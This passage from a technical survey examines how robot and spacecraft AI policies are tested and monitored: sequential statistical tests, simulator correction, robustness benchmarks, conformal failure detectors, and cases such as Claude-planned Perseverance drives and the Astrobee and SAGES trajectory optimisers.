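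Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, STEP, that allows the engineer to look after every trial. The engineer first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the possible trials. For each stage, an optimisation program works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping, while keeping the total risk so far within its allowance. The results included the following comparisons, the last of them in simulation:

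| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and later version | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and less frequent clutter | 59%, 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, two different models | 68%, 76% | 100 | Undecided |
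| Stacking cubes, two different models | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

Raising the limit from 50 to 500 towel trials increased the number needed only from 19 to 23, so keeping the option of continuing adds few trials. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, with the largest savings in the hardest comparisons. Small differences still take many trials to confirm. If the true success rates in the carrot tests equalled the measured ones, a reliable decision would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy. Distinguishing a policy that fails in 3% of runs from one that never fails would take about as many trials as the cube comparison, at the same 1% risk of a false conclusion.

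*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores for partial progress. For safety, an engineer could score each trial by the smallest gap between the robot and a person, which is more informative than whether they touched.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and dividing a 10% risk of error equally among them leaves less than 0.5% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reuses the risk assigned to a pair once that pair is settled, which makes the remaining pairs easier to decide. This roughly halved the number of real trials in a ranking of four policies. In a ranking of seven, the best five were still indistinguishable after 5,106 trials.

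AnyRank can also use simulated results to decide how to divide the risk among the pairs at the start. A poor simulator can waste trials but doesn't invalidate the ranking. In another towel-folding test, even a video world model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated results can also enter the estimate itself. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. They simulate the policy in n + N scenes, choose n of these at random and repeat them on the real robot. If fᵢ is the simulated score in scene i and Yᵢ the real one, the estimate of the real average is

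μ = (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers all the scenes, and the second covers only the paired ones. Suppose the average simulated score is 0.80 over 760 scenes. In the 60 paired scenes, which the real robot also attempted, the simulated average is 0.78 and the real average is 0.65. The simulator overestimates the score in these scenes by an average of 0.13, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67.

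This is more precise than using the 60 real scores alone only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real scores, so the simulator helps only if ρ exceeds 0.5.

The experiments fit this rule. A diffusion policy trained to put a tomato on a plate attempted the same task with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 paired ones narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, at 90% confidence rather than 95%. Badithela and colleagues estimate that simulation saved over 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for an interval that narrow. Each of the 60 real scores was an average of five attempts, so the test still involved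 300 real runs. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. Without π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation did not help.

SureSim's guarantee requires the real and simulated scenes to come from the same distribution. In these experiments, most of the extra simulated objects came from a digital library and had no physical counterparts, so the guarantee holds only as far as the collection of simulated objects resembles the collection of physical ones.

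More simulations also can't make up for too few real trials. Suppose the simulator and the real robot agree on success or failure in all 60 paired trials. By the zero-failure bound, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of scenes. Even if a million further simulations contain no failure, the real failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%.

### Rare failures and tested assumptions

In one test by Nath and colleagues, a simulated quadcopter hit an obstacle seven times in a million flights. An engineer using only real trials would need about 430,000 flights without a collision to show that the collision rate is no higher than that. At one flight per minute, day and night, this would take almost ten months, and any retraining would restart the count. Trials alone are therefore not enough for failures that are rare and catastrophic.

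Proofs and simulations can cover such failures, but only if their assumptions are correct, and a few trials can reveal a lot about whether they are. The proof for the robot driving beside a wall, for example, assumed disturbances of at most 0.02 metres per step. On a wet floor with larger disturbances, the robot could still complete dozens of runs without touching the wall. An engineer who counts only collisions would record all these runs as successes, but if the engineer also measures the disturbances, the first run may show that the proof doesn't apply.

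The same is true of the ground robot that needed 1.31 metres of separation from a person. That figure assumed braking at 2 metres per second squared. The engineer can test this assumption with a few fully loaded stops, without putting anyone in danger. If the robot brakes at only half the assumed rate, the required separation rises to 2.36 metres.

Measurements have the same statistical limit as failure counts. If the disturbance stays below 0.02 metres in 50 independent runs, it could still exceed that value in up to 5.8% of runs. But the plan near the wall tolerates disturbances of up to 0.075 metres, and the engineer can use physical limits, such as the motors' maximum force or the heaviest load the gripper can hold, to rule out anything larger. Such a limit is harder to find for people. The separation of 1.31 metres assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, and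 50 trials with people walking don't rule out someone running.

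## Testing under changed conditions and detecting unfamiliar ones

A robot that succeeds fifty times on a dry floor may still fail on a wet one, so testers also vary the conditions. They move the camera, dim the lights or reword the instruction, and measure how much performance falls. They can't try every change in advance, so the robot also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions while it works.

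### Changing one factor at a time

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does 40 tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. The instruction, objects and background stay the same, and the objects' starting positions differ too little to notice. Vision-language-action models often succeed in over 90% of these tests.

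Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the tasks but changed seven factors separately, and tested ten models. The success rates of four of them, in percent, were as follows:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
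| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced performance the most, because both alter how a position in the image relates to a movement of the arm. The testers moved only the camera that watches the whole scene, so models with a second camera on the robot's wrist kept one unchanged view. This probably explains much of the gap between the first two columns. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

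The models' scores under unaltered conditions differ by less than three percentage points in the table. These scores don't predict the gap after a camera change, when one model succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 4%.

### How a high score can hide near-total failure

If a test always puts an object in the same place, a model that has memorised the place scores as well as one that locates the object. Zhou and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the scene. A model instructed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing grasped a can of soup when they swapped it for the bottle, and closed the gripper on the empty spot when they removed the bottle. Moving an object by more than 0.2 simulator distance units reduced the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA to zero, and the stronger π0.5 reached zero at about 0.4. The cup policy that produced a recorded grasp when shown a picture of a cat behaved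 similarly.

Models can also seem robust to rewording because they largely ignore the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the soup. A rewording test can't reveal this fault, since a model can pass it by ignoring the words. Testers also need cases in which different words should produce different behaviour. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes tests with an instruction from another task, random English words and no instruction.

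However, OpenVLA-OFT does not entirely ignore language. In Chen, Li and colleagues' *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), adding competing text to the instruction cut the model's success to 0.4% of its normal level, so extra words evidently did far more harm than missing ones.

### Severity, delay and hidden physics

Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 changes in conditions, each at three levels of severity, with 13,200 altered runs per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both succeeded in 95% of unaltered runs averaged 57% and 50% with the changes. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most damaging change, and the models kept an average of 33% of their normal success rate. They kept 39% when there was noise in the measured position of the gripper, and 48% when there was a delay before each action took effect.

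The severity levels show why one mild test is not enough. With slight motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. With strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept 0.5%. Engineers need to know at what severity such a drop begins to state the conditions in which a robot may operate.

The overall averages are less useful for that purpose because they depend on which changes were tested. Ten of the 22 changes affect the camera image and only two affect the physical scene. A robot in a well-lit factory with an unreliable network should be judged mainly on how well it handles delay.

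Some changes do not appear in the image. *RoboAda* (2026) tests changes in friction, load, stiffness and delay while leaving the images unchanged. In a pilot, making objects 20 times heavier or cutting friction to a tenth had no effect on success. However, the median object in the simulator weighs 23 grams, so 20 times its weight is 460 grams, which is still an ordinary load for an arm. The main tests therefore multiplied the masses by 100 and 200.

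A tester also has to check that the altered task is still possible. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) moves the robot's base by up to 15 centimetres and turns it by up to 25 degrees. A simple controller confirmed that the robot could still reach the required positions in 26 of 40 cases. Some of the tested models solved 13 of the other 14 cases, so the controller's failure was poor evidence that a case was impossible.

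Changes can also occur together. Suppose that changing the camera and changing the starting pose each reduce OpenVLA-OFT's success by the same proportion whether or not the other change is present. From the table, its success with both changes would be

97.1% × (59.7/97.1) × (37.2/97.1) = 22.9%

The real figure could be lower if the changes worsen each other's effects, and testing one change at a time cannot show whether they do. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) therefore tests six changes separately and then all together, from matched starting states.

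### Newer models and real robots

Newer models have fixed some of these weaknesses, but different models have fixed different ones. On the LIBERO-Plus tests, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success after changes to the robot's starting pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. The same model scored 98.2% under standard conditions, but only 60.9% after camera changes and 58.4% after layout changes. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored higher after layout changes, at 82.1%, but lower after starting-pose changes, at 66.0%. A third model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), showed no drop in success when testers reworded the instruction, but succeeded in only 9.8% of runs after camera changes. Each new model therefore needs the full set of tests, including those its predecessor passed.

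Tests on real robots are fewer and smaller than simulated ones. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes a practical set in which the tester moves the object by 10 centimetres, adds clutter, switches off the room light, covers the table with a cloth, moves the camera or changes the arm's starting pose. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), success fell only from 78.3% to 76.7% with a new background and to 71.7% with new wording. These small drops do not contradict the simulations, because the testers chose tasks that the policies already did well and did not change the camera or the starting pose. The fall from 78.3% to 76.7% is also just one more failure in 60 trials, ten on each of six tasks.

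Most of these benchmarks count only whether the robot finished the task. Closing the gripper on empty air and knocking a glass off the table are then scored as the same failure, and a robot that finishes after hitting something counts as a success. *RoboPRO* (2026) adds measures of hazardous contact with the surroundings and objects not involved in the task. For safety-critical use, an engineer would want these measures for every changed condition.

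### Signals that something is unusual

During operation, the robot receives no label identifying which factor has changed, so a monitor computes a score from the observations or the proposed actions and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

One way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to measure how far the current observation is from observations in successful runs. A shadow can change the raw pixels as much as a missing object does, so monitors usually compare the policy's internal representation of the image, called an embedding. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that measures this distance with two small networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on embeddings from successful runs. Because it isn't trained on unfamiliar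 embeddings, the two networks' outputs differ on them, and the size of the difference is the score.

A second signal is disagreement between successive action chunks. The sorting arm executed six of its sixteen proposed actions before generating the next chunk, so the last ten actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first ten of the next. If the old chunk goes left of an obstacle and the new one goes right, something may be wrong, or a policy that has learned both routes may have sampled a different one by chance. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, 2024) therefore draw many samples each time and compare the two distributions. Their measure, STAC, adds up these differences over the run.

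The third signal is the spread among samples drawn for a single observation. FIPER measures it by sorting the samples into bins and computing their entropy, which depends on how many bins they occupy. Variance is a poor measure because it can fall when the policy's plans become less clear. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 0.3 metres to the left and half pass 0.3 metres to the right. The policy has two clear plans, and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. If the samples instead lie evenly between those two positions, including across the obstacle, the standard deviation falls to 0.17 metres. With eight bins, the entropy is 1 bit for the two clear plans and 3 bits for the even spread, so entropy correctly ranks the even spread as more uncertain.

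All of these signals can miss a policy that does the wrong thing without behaving erratically. Agia and colleagues' complete monitor, Sentinel, therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so this check is better suited to detecting a stalled robot than to preventing a collision with a person.

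### Deriving the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. The engineer collects n successful runs and records the highest score in each. The engineer then sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these n scores, choosing k to give the desired false-alarm rate.

Assume that a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 highest scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, so

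P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)

To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below a target α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 50 runs and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the engineer takes the 49th smallest score. The probability is then 2/51, or 3.9%. The 48th smallest score would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 calibration runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this arrangement. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score gives a false-alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia and colleagues and the FIPER team each had only ten calibration runs for their real robots.

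Using the highest score in each run matters because a monitor checks many times during each run. If each of 50 independent checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) stresses that many individual thresholds will miss the target. When the threshold is the 49th smallest score from 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for about 28% of calibration sets. With 19 runs, it exceeds 5% for 38% of sets.

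Most importantly, the derivation does not involve failed runs. A monitor that gave each run a random score would satisfy the 3.9% bound but would catch only 3.9% of the failures.

The bound also does not cover successful runs that differ from the calibration runs, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states for its own detector. New lighting, or a safety filter that pushes the arm off its usual path, can break exchangeability. Even a filter that only brakes makes runs longer, which would raise a score that adds up over time, such as STAC. Engineers should therefore collect the calibration runs with the filter switched on.

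### What the detectors caught

Sentinel was an early test of these ideas on diffusion policies. In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures in which the policy was consistently wrong, but adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% by the zero-failure bound.

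In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores for detecting failures, using a framework called FAIL-Detect. They tested four simulated tasks, with the camera jolted by 10 centimetres in some runs, and two tasks on real robots, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing would give 50%. The best scores' balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. These averages are somewhat inflated because they use whichever score did best in each setting. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended.

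FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the proposed actions have high entropy. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel, and compared several alarm rules:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, one fixed threshold each | 59% | 13% | 45% of time limit |
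| Both signals, conformal band over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal, conformal band over time | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The researchers recommend the rule that caught 91% of failures, but their proof doesn't cover it. This rule sets a separate threshold for each moment, so false alarms can accumulate over the run. The first two rules do have a guarantee, but averaged over the test settings, they flagged 13% and 16% of successes against a false-alarm target of 5.5%. This is probably because the test included successes under altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also reused their training runs for calibration, which the proof doesn't allow.

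With a false-alarm rate of 35%, most alarms would be false if failures are rare. If a policy fails in 5% of its runs, 1,000 runs contain 50 failures and 950 successes. The recommended rule would catch about 46 of the failures but also flag about 333 of the successes, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Operators may well start to ignore the alarms.

### Comparing a detector with a clock

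A successful run usually stops when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A monitor can therefore appear accurate just by flagging any run that lasts long enough. In one pair of recorded chair-pushing runs, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48, so an alarm set to go off at step 24 would classify both correctly without any sensor data.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calibrated such a clock in the same way as the real detectors. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On one, pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Under Sentinel's rules for the real chair task, the clock scored 0.90, STAC between 0.75 and 0.85, and GPT-4o 0.95. In a separate test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

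FIPER did better when the scoring gave more credit to earlier alarms, and the clock never significantly outperformed it on that measure. Li and colleagues also ran a comparison using only the runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum length, where a clock scores 0.5 by construction. FIPER scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs to judge, so it provides some information, but much less than the headline accuracy suggests. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that these visual monitors give a useful early warning.

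The timing figures have a similar weakness, because an alarm after 30% of the time limit is early only if the robot has not already dropped the object. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to label the moment of failure in recorded runs, and counted only alarms raised by that moment. Across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, its detector caught an average of 26% of failures in time on unfamiliar real-robot tasks, whereas a detector that flagged failed and successful runs equally often would average 20%.

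### Putting a limit on missed failures

To limit missed failures, an engineer needs examples of failure, to which the same ranking argument applies in reverse. If the engineer takes the highest score from each of 19 failed runs and sets the threshold just below the lowest of these, it would miss a new failure at most 5% of the time, provided that the new failure is exchangeable with the old ones. But this threshold may be so low that it also flags most successful runs, in which case no threshold meets the targets for both false alarms and missed failures.

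Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate for the false-alarm and detection targets together, using a method that gives no threshold when it cannot support both. In simulation, it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. When it did give one, it met both targets in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of experiments and the detection target in 57% to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments on unfamiliar tasks.

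Declining is useful because the engineer learns before deployment that the detector is too weak for the job. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is harder to fix. A monitor most needs to catch failures under new conditions, but these are the least likely to resemble the failures in the calibration set.

### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but dangerous

In the box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs after the researchers changed the size of the box. Three embedding-based detectors flagged every run, including the successes, and one of them raised its alarm after an average of 1.6 seconds. Stopping at every alarm would have prevented the failures, but the robot would never have closed a box of a new size. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes, because it responded to erratic behaviour instead of to the box.

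Xu and colleagues met the same problem on real robots. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of their detectors performed worse when the towel was crumpled or a new colour, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating thresholds separately for each new setting worked better, but it requires successful runs in that setting, which would not be available when conditions change unexpectedly. They add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of those alarms may have been justified.

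Identifying how conditions have changed isn't enough to predict whether a robot will fail. The detector in *VLA-Scope* (2026) identified the type of change correctly in 91% of cases, but runs with the same type of change could still succeed or fail. The detector therefore estimates the risk of failure separately, from the robot's actions and the policy's internal state. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes anomalies to a vision-language model, which discards those that look harmless.

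The opposite error, failing to flag a changed condition, is more dangerous. A heavier load that looks the same produces a familiar image, and a policy reaching for a remembered position may propose the same movement every time. Without its filter, the sorting arm broke the standstill rule even in the runs where it finished the task. Calibration runs have to be safe as well as successful, because a monitor calibrated on the sorting arm's completed runs would classify moving within reach of a person's hand as normal.

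A strict novelty detector would also reject many of the new behaviours that make a generative planner useful. A detector that compared whole paths with the training paths would have flagged every new combination of movements that Eq-Net completed on a real robot arm. The detector is better used to select proposals for a closer check, such as a reachable-set computation, whose result doesn't depend on whether anyone has demonstrated the motion before.

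## Spacecraft and rover cases

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of check at a time, but in three recent space projects, engineers placed several checks around one model. One project ran on a Mars mission, one ran aboard the International Space Station, and the third has run in simulation and on a laboratory table.

### Claude's route for Perseverance

Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover during a drive because radio signals take too long to arrive. In December 2025 they took about 20 minutes each way. On 10 December the Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres per minute. If one of its pictures had shown trouble ahead, the rover would have driven another 66 metres in the 40 minutes needed to send the picture to Earth and a stop command back. For 28 years, human drivers have therefore planned each route in advance as a list of waypoints,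 usually no more than 100 metres apart. A bad route can end a mission, as when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the waypoints for the drives on 8 and 10 December. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed images taken from Mars orbit and slope data from elevation maps, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, revised the waypoints several times and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

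JPL then ran the commands through its virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. The simulation confirmed that the commands were compatible with the flight software, predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards. The 500,000 figure counts the quantities in the simulation, not the different situations it covered. Even with that many variables, a simulator can misplace terrain features such as sand ripples.

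The human drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that, besides the change near the ripples, the drivers planned the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's view of the ground ahead. NASA JPL therefore overstates the case when it says the route was made without input from human route planners and that the model used the same imagery and data as they do. This matters for organising a review, because a second reviewer with only the orbital data would have had no better view of the ripples than the model did.

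The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, provided a further check. It photographs the ground during the drive, builds a 3D map of hazards and picks a path between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the second drive, shows the alternative paths the software considered as the rover moved. AutoNav can choose only paths inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. It can steer around a rock that doesn't appear in the orbital pictures, but it can't plan far ahead, so poor waypoints could still lead the rover towards ground it can't cross.

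The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. We can infer very little about a failure rate from two successes, as the zero-failure bound showed, and these two depended on the model, simulation, drivers and AutoNav together. The drivers edited Claude's route before the rover drove it, so we don't know whether the rover would have got stuck near the ripples on the original route. To judge the model separately, JPL could record how often the drivers change a route for safety reasons, which would be informative over a hundred reviewed routes even if the rover drove none of them.

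The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. It is unclear how much they have used it since. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described NASA as testing an AI tool to prepare the rover's routes. In October the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world, at 45.22 kilometres. *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (NASA JPL, 2026) credits AutoNav, which evaluated the terrain for over 90% of that distance, and reports that planners on Earth chose the waypoints. The two December drives make up 1% of the total.

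### Sequential convex programming, step by step

Human review suits a rover whose next drive can wait until someone has looked at the route. A robot that has to plan within seconds needs software that can repair a faulty proposal. Both of the other projects used sequential convex programming (SCP), a standard trajectory optimisation method, for these repairs.

Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, used it to plan for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies around inside the station by blowing out cabin air. The planner looks for the trajectory that needs the least effort, subject to the equations of motion, the limits on speed and force, and a minimum clearance from obstacles. Obstacles make the set of permitted trajectories non-convex, and so do the equations for rotation. SCP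 replaces this hard problem with a series of convex ones, which a standard solver can handle:

1. Start with a reference trajectory, such as a straight line from start to goal.
2. Replace each curved equation or constraint with its tangent at the reference.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem. A penalty with weight ω discourages broken constraints, and also discourages moving further than a distance Δ from the reference, because the tangents are accurate only nearby.
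4. If the new trajectory moved further than Δ anyway, discard it and raise ω. If the tangents turn out to be a poor match for the true equations there, discard it and reduce Δ.
5. Otherwise, make the new trajectory the reference. If it still breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance, raise ω.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the trajectory settles. If ω passes a set maximum, report failure.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the centre of a post, and one waypoint of the reference lies 0.2 metres north of that centre. The tangent constraint at that waypoint requires it to be at least 0.5 metres north. If Δ allows the waypoint to move 0.1 metres per round, it satisfies the constraint after three rounds.

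SCP generally finds a local optimum, the best trajectory near its starting guess, so the waypoint stays on the side of the post where it started, even if the route to the south is shorter. But SCP includes the equations of motion in its constraints, whereas the projection methods moved each waypoint separately. Two successive waypoints therefore can't end up on opposite sides of the post if the robot can't cover that distance in one time step.

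When SCP converges, the trajectory satisfies the constraints the engineers specified, within the planner's tolerance and at the times it checks. When SCP fails, a safe trajectory may still exist, and a different starting guess might have led to it. If SCP reaches its iteration limit before converging, the algorithm as published by Banerjee and colleagues returns the latest trajectory instead of reporting failure. The receiving software should therefore check the constraints again before the robot moves.

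### Astrobee on the Space Station

Banerjee and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the solver with a good starting guess, which should reduce the computation it needs. The network takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and returns the coefficients of cubic curves for the robot's motion and controls. They trained it on about 11,000 solved problems from a simulated station module and 2,000 from a simulated laboratory table.

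This network is a regression model, not a generative one, so the experiment is evidence about the checking scheme, which works the same way whatever produced the proposal.

The flight took place on 13 February 2025. Astrobee flew 18 trajectories, each with several segments. It flew each trajectory from a straight-line guess and from the network's guess, with these average results:

| Type of motion | Iterations, straight line | Iterations, network | Seconds, straight line | Seconds, network |
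|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 2,096 | 2,357 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| With rotation | 634 | 254 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Familiar obstacles | 4,182 | 2,106 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

The counts are in the thousands because they include the small steps inside each convex problem. The network cut them by 60% for motions with rotation and by 50% for obstacles like those in its training data. It didn't help with translation alone, where the problem is already convex.

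The network didn't help with unfamiliar obstacles either. Most of its proposals were infeasible, for example because they went straight through the obstacle. The solver had to repair them, which took slightly longer than starting from a straight line. This is the most useful result of the flight for safety, because the model failed as one would expect outside its training data and the failure used about a second and a half of computing time.

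Banerjee and colleagues report that both starting guesses led to the same final trajectory, but their averages suggest that this wasn't always so. With familiar obstacles, the final trajectories from the network's guesses needed 32% less effort on average than those from the other guesses, and with unfamiliar obstacles they needed 12% more. These averages would have matched if the two guesses had always led to the same local optimum. A proposal can therefore influence what the robot does even after an optimiser has corrected it.

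The obstacles were virtual, so a planning error could not have caused a collision with one. Ground operators were ready to take over by remote control, and a second Astrobee was on standby in its dock. The main practical problem was localisation, which the optimiser did not control. Astrobee finds its position by recognising visual features in the module, and its estimate drifted where there were few of them, even when the planned trajectory was optimal. The team kept the robot in areas with plenty of features, limited its rotation and added logic to abort the run.

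Varying processor load also limited the time available for computation, so the team made the iteration limit, tolerances and time step adjustable during operation. This was sensible, but each setting affects what "converged" means, so a safety case would have to set the loosest values the software may use.

### From ART to SAGES

SAGES, a system from Stanford University, takes a one-sentence instruction, such as to approach a satellite over a given number of orbits and then circle it, whereas Astrobee's planner received a start and a goal. Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) describe SAGES in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous*. They built it on the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer (ART), which Guffanti and colleagues had proposed.

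ART proposes a trajectory that saves fuel, and SCP then minimises the fuel further. SAGES's transformer proposes controls that fit the command, and the known equations of motion supply the states. SCP then minimises

J + λ Σ ‖x(k) − x̂(k)‖²

where J is the fuel cost, x̂ the transformer's trajectory and λ the weight on staying close to it. The safety constraints are hard, while agreement with the command enters only through this closeness. If the two conflict, the command gives way.

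The main test was a simulated approach to a satellite in low Earth orbit, lasting five orbits. The spacecraft had to stay outside a 25-metre sphere around the target, even if its thrusters failed and it drifted for a whole orbit, about 92 minutes, after any complete or partial burn. Before SCP corrected them, the transformer's proposals met this requirement in 8% to 23% of cases, depending on the manoeuvre, compared with at most 2% for trajectories from a simpler optimiser that ignored the sphere.

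Takubo and colleagues then ran SCP and checked whether the result still did what the command asked. The strict test uses the same tolerances as the training data, and the loose test triples them. All the commands had wordings that the model had not seen, and the figures are percentages:

| Manoeuvre | Converged | Correct, strict | Correct, loose | Converged, fuel only | Correct (loose), fuel only |
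|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and circle | 100 | 90 | 100 | 78 | 49 |
| Approach and hold | 94 | 63 | 92 | 85 | 79 |
| Fast pass beneath | 96 | 95 | 95 | 85 | 81 |
| Fly-by with wide separation | 100 | 12 | 62 | 65 | 0 |
| Approach, circle, leave (first version) | 100 | 51 | 92 | 78 | 0 |
| Approach, circle, leave (second version) | 100 | 73 | 96 | 48 | 0 |

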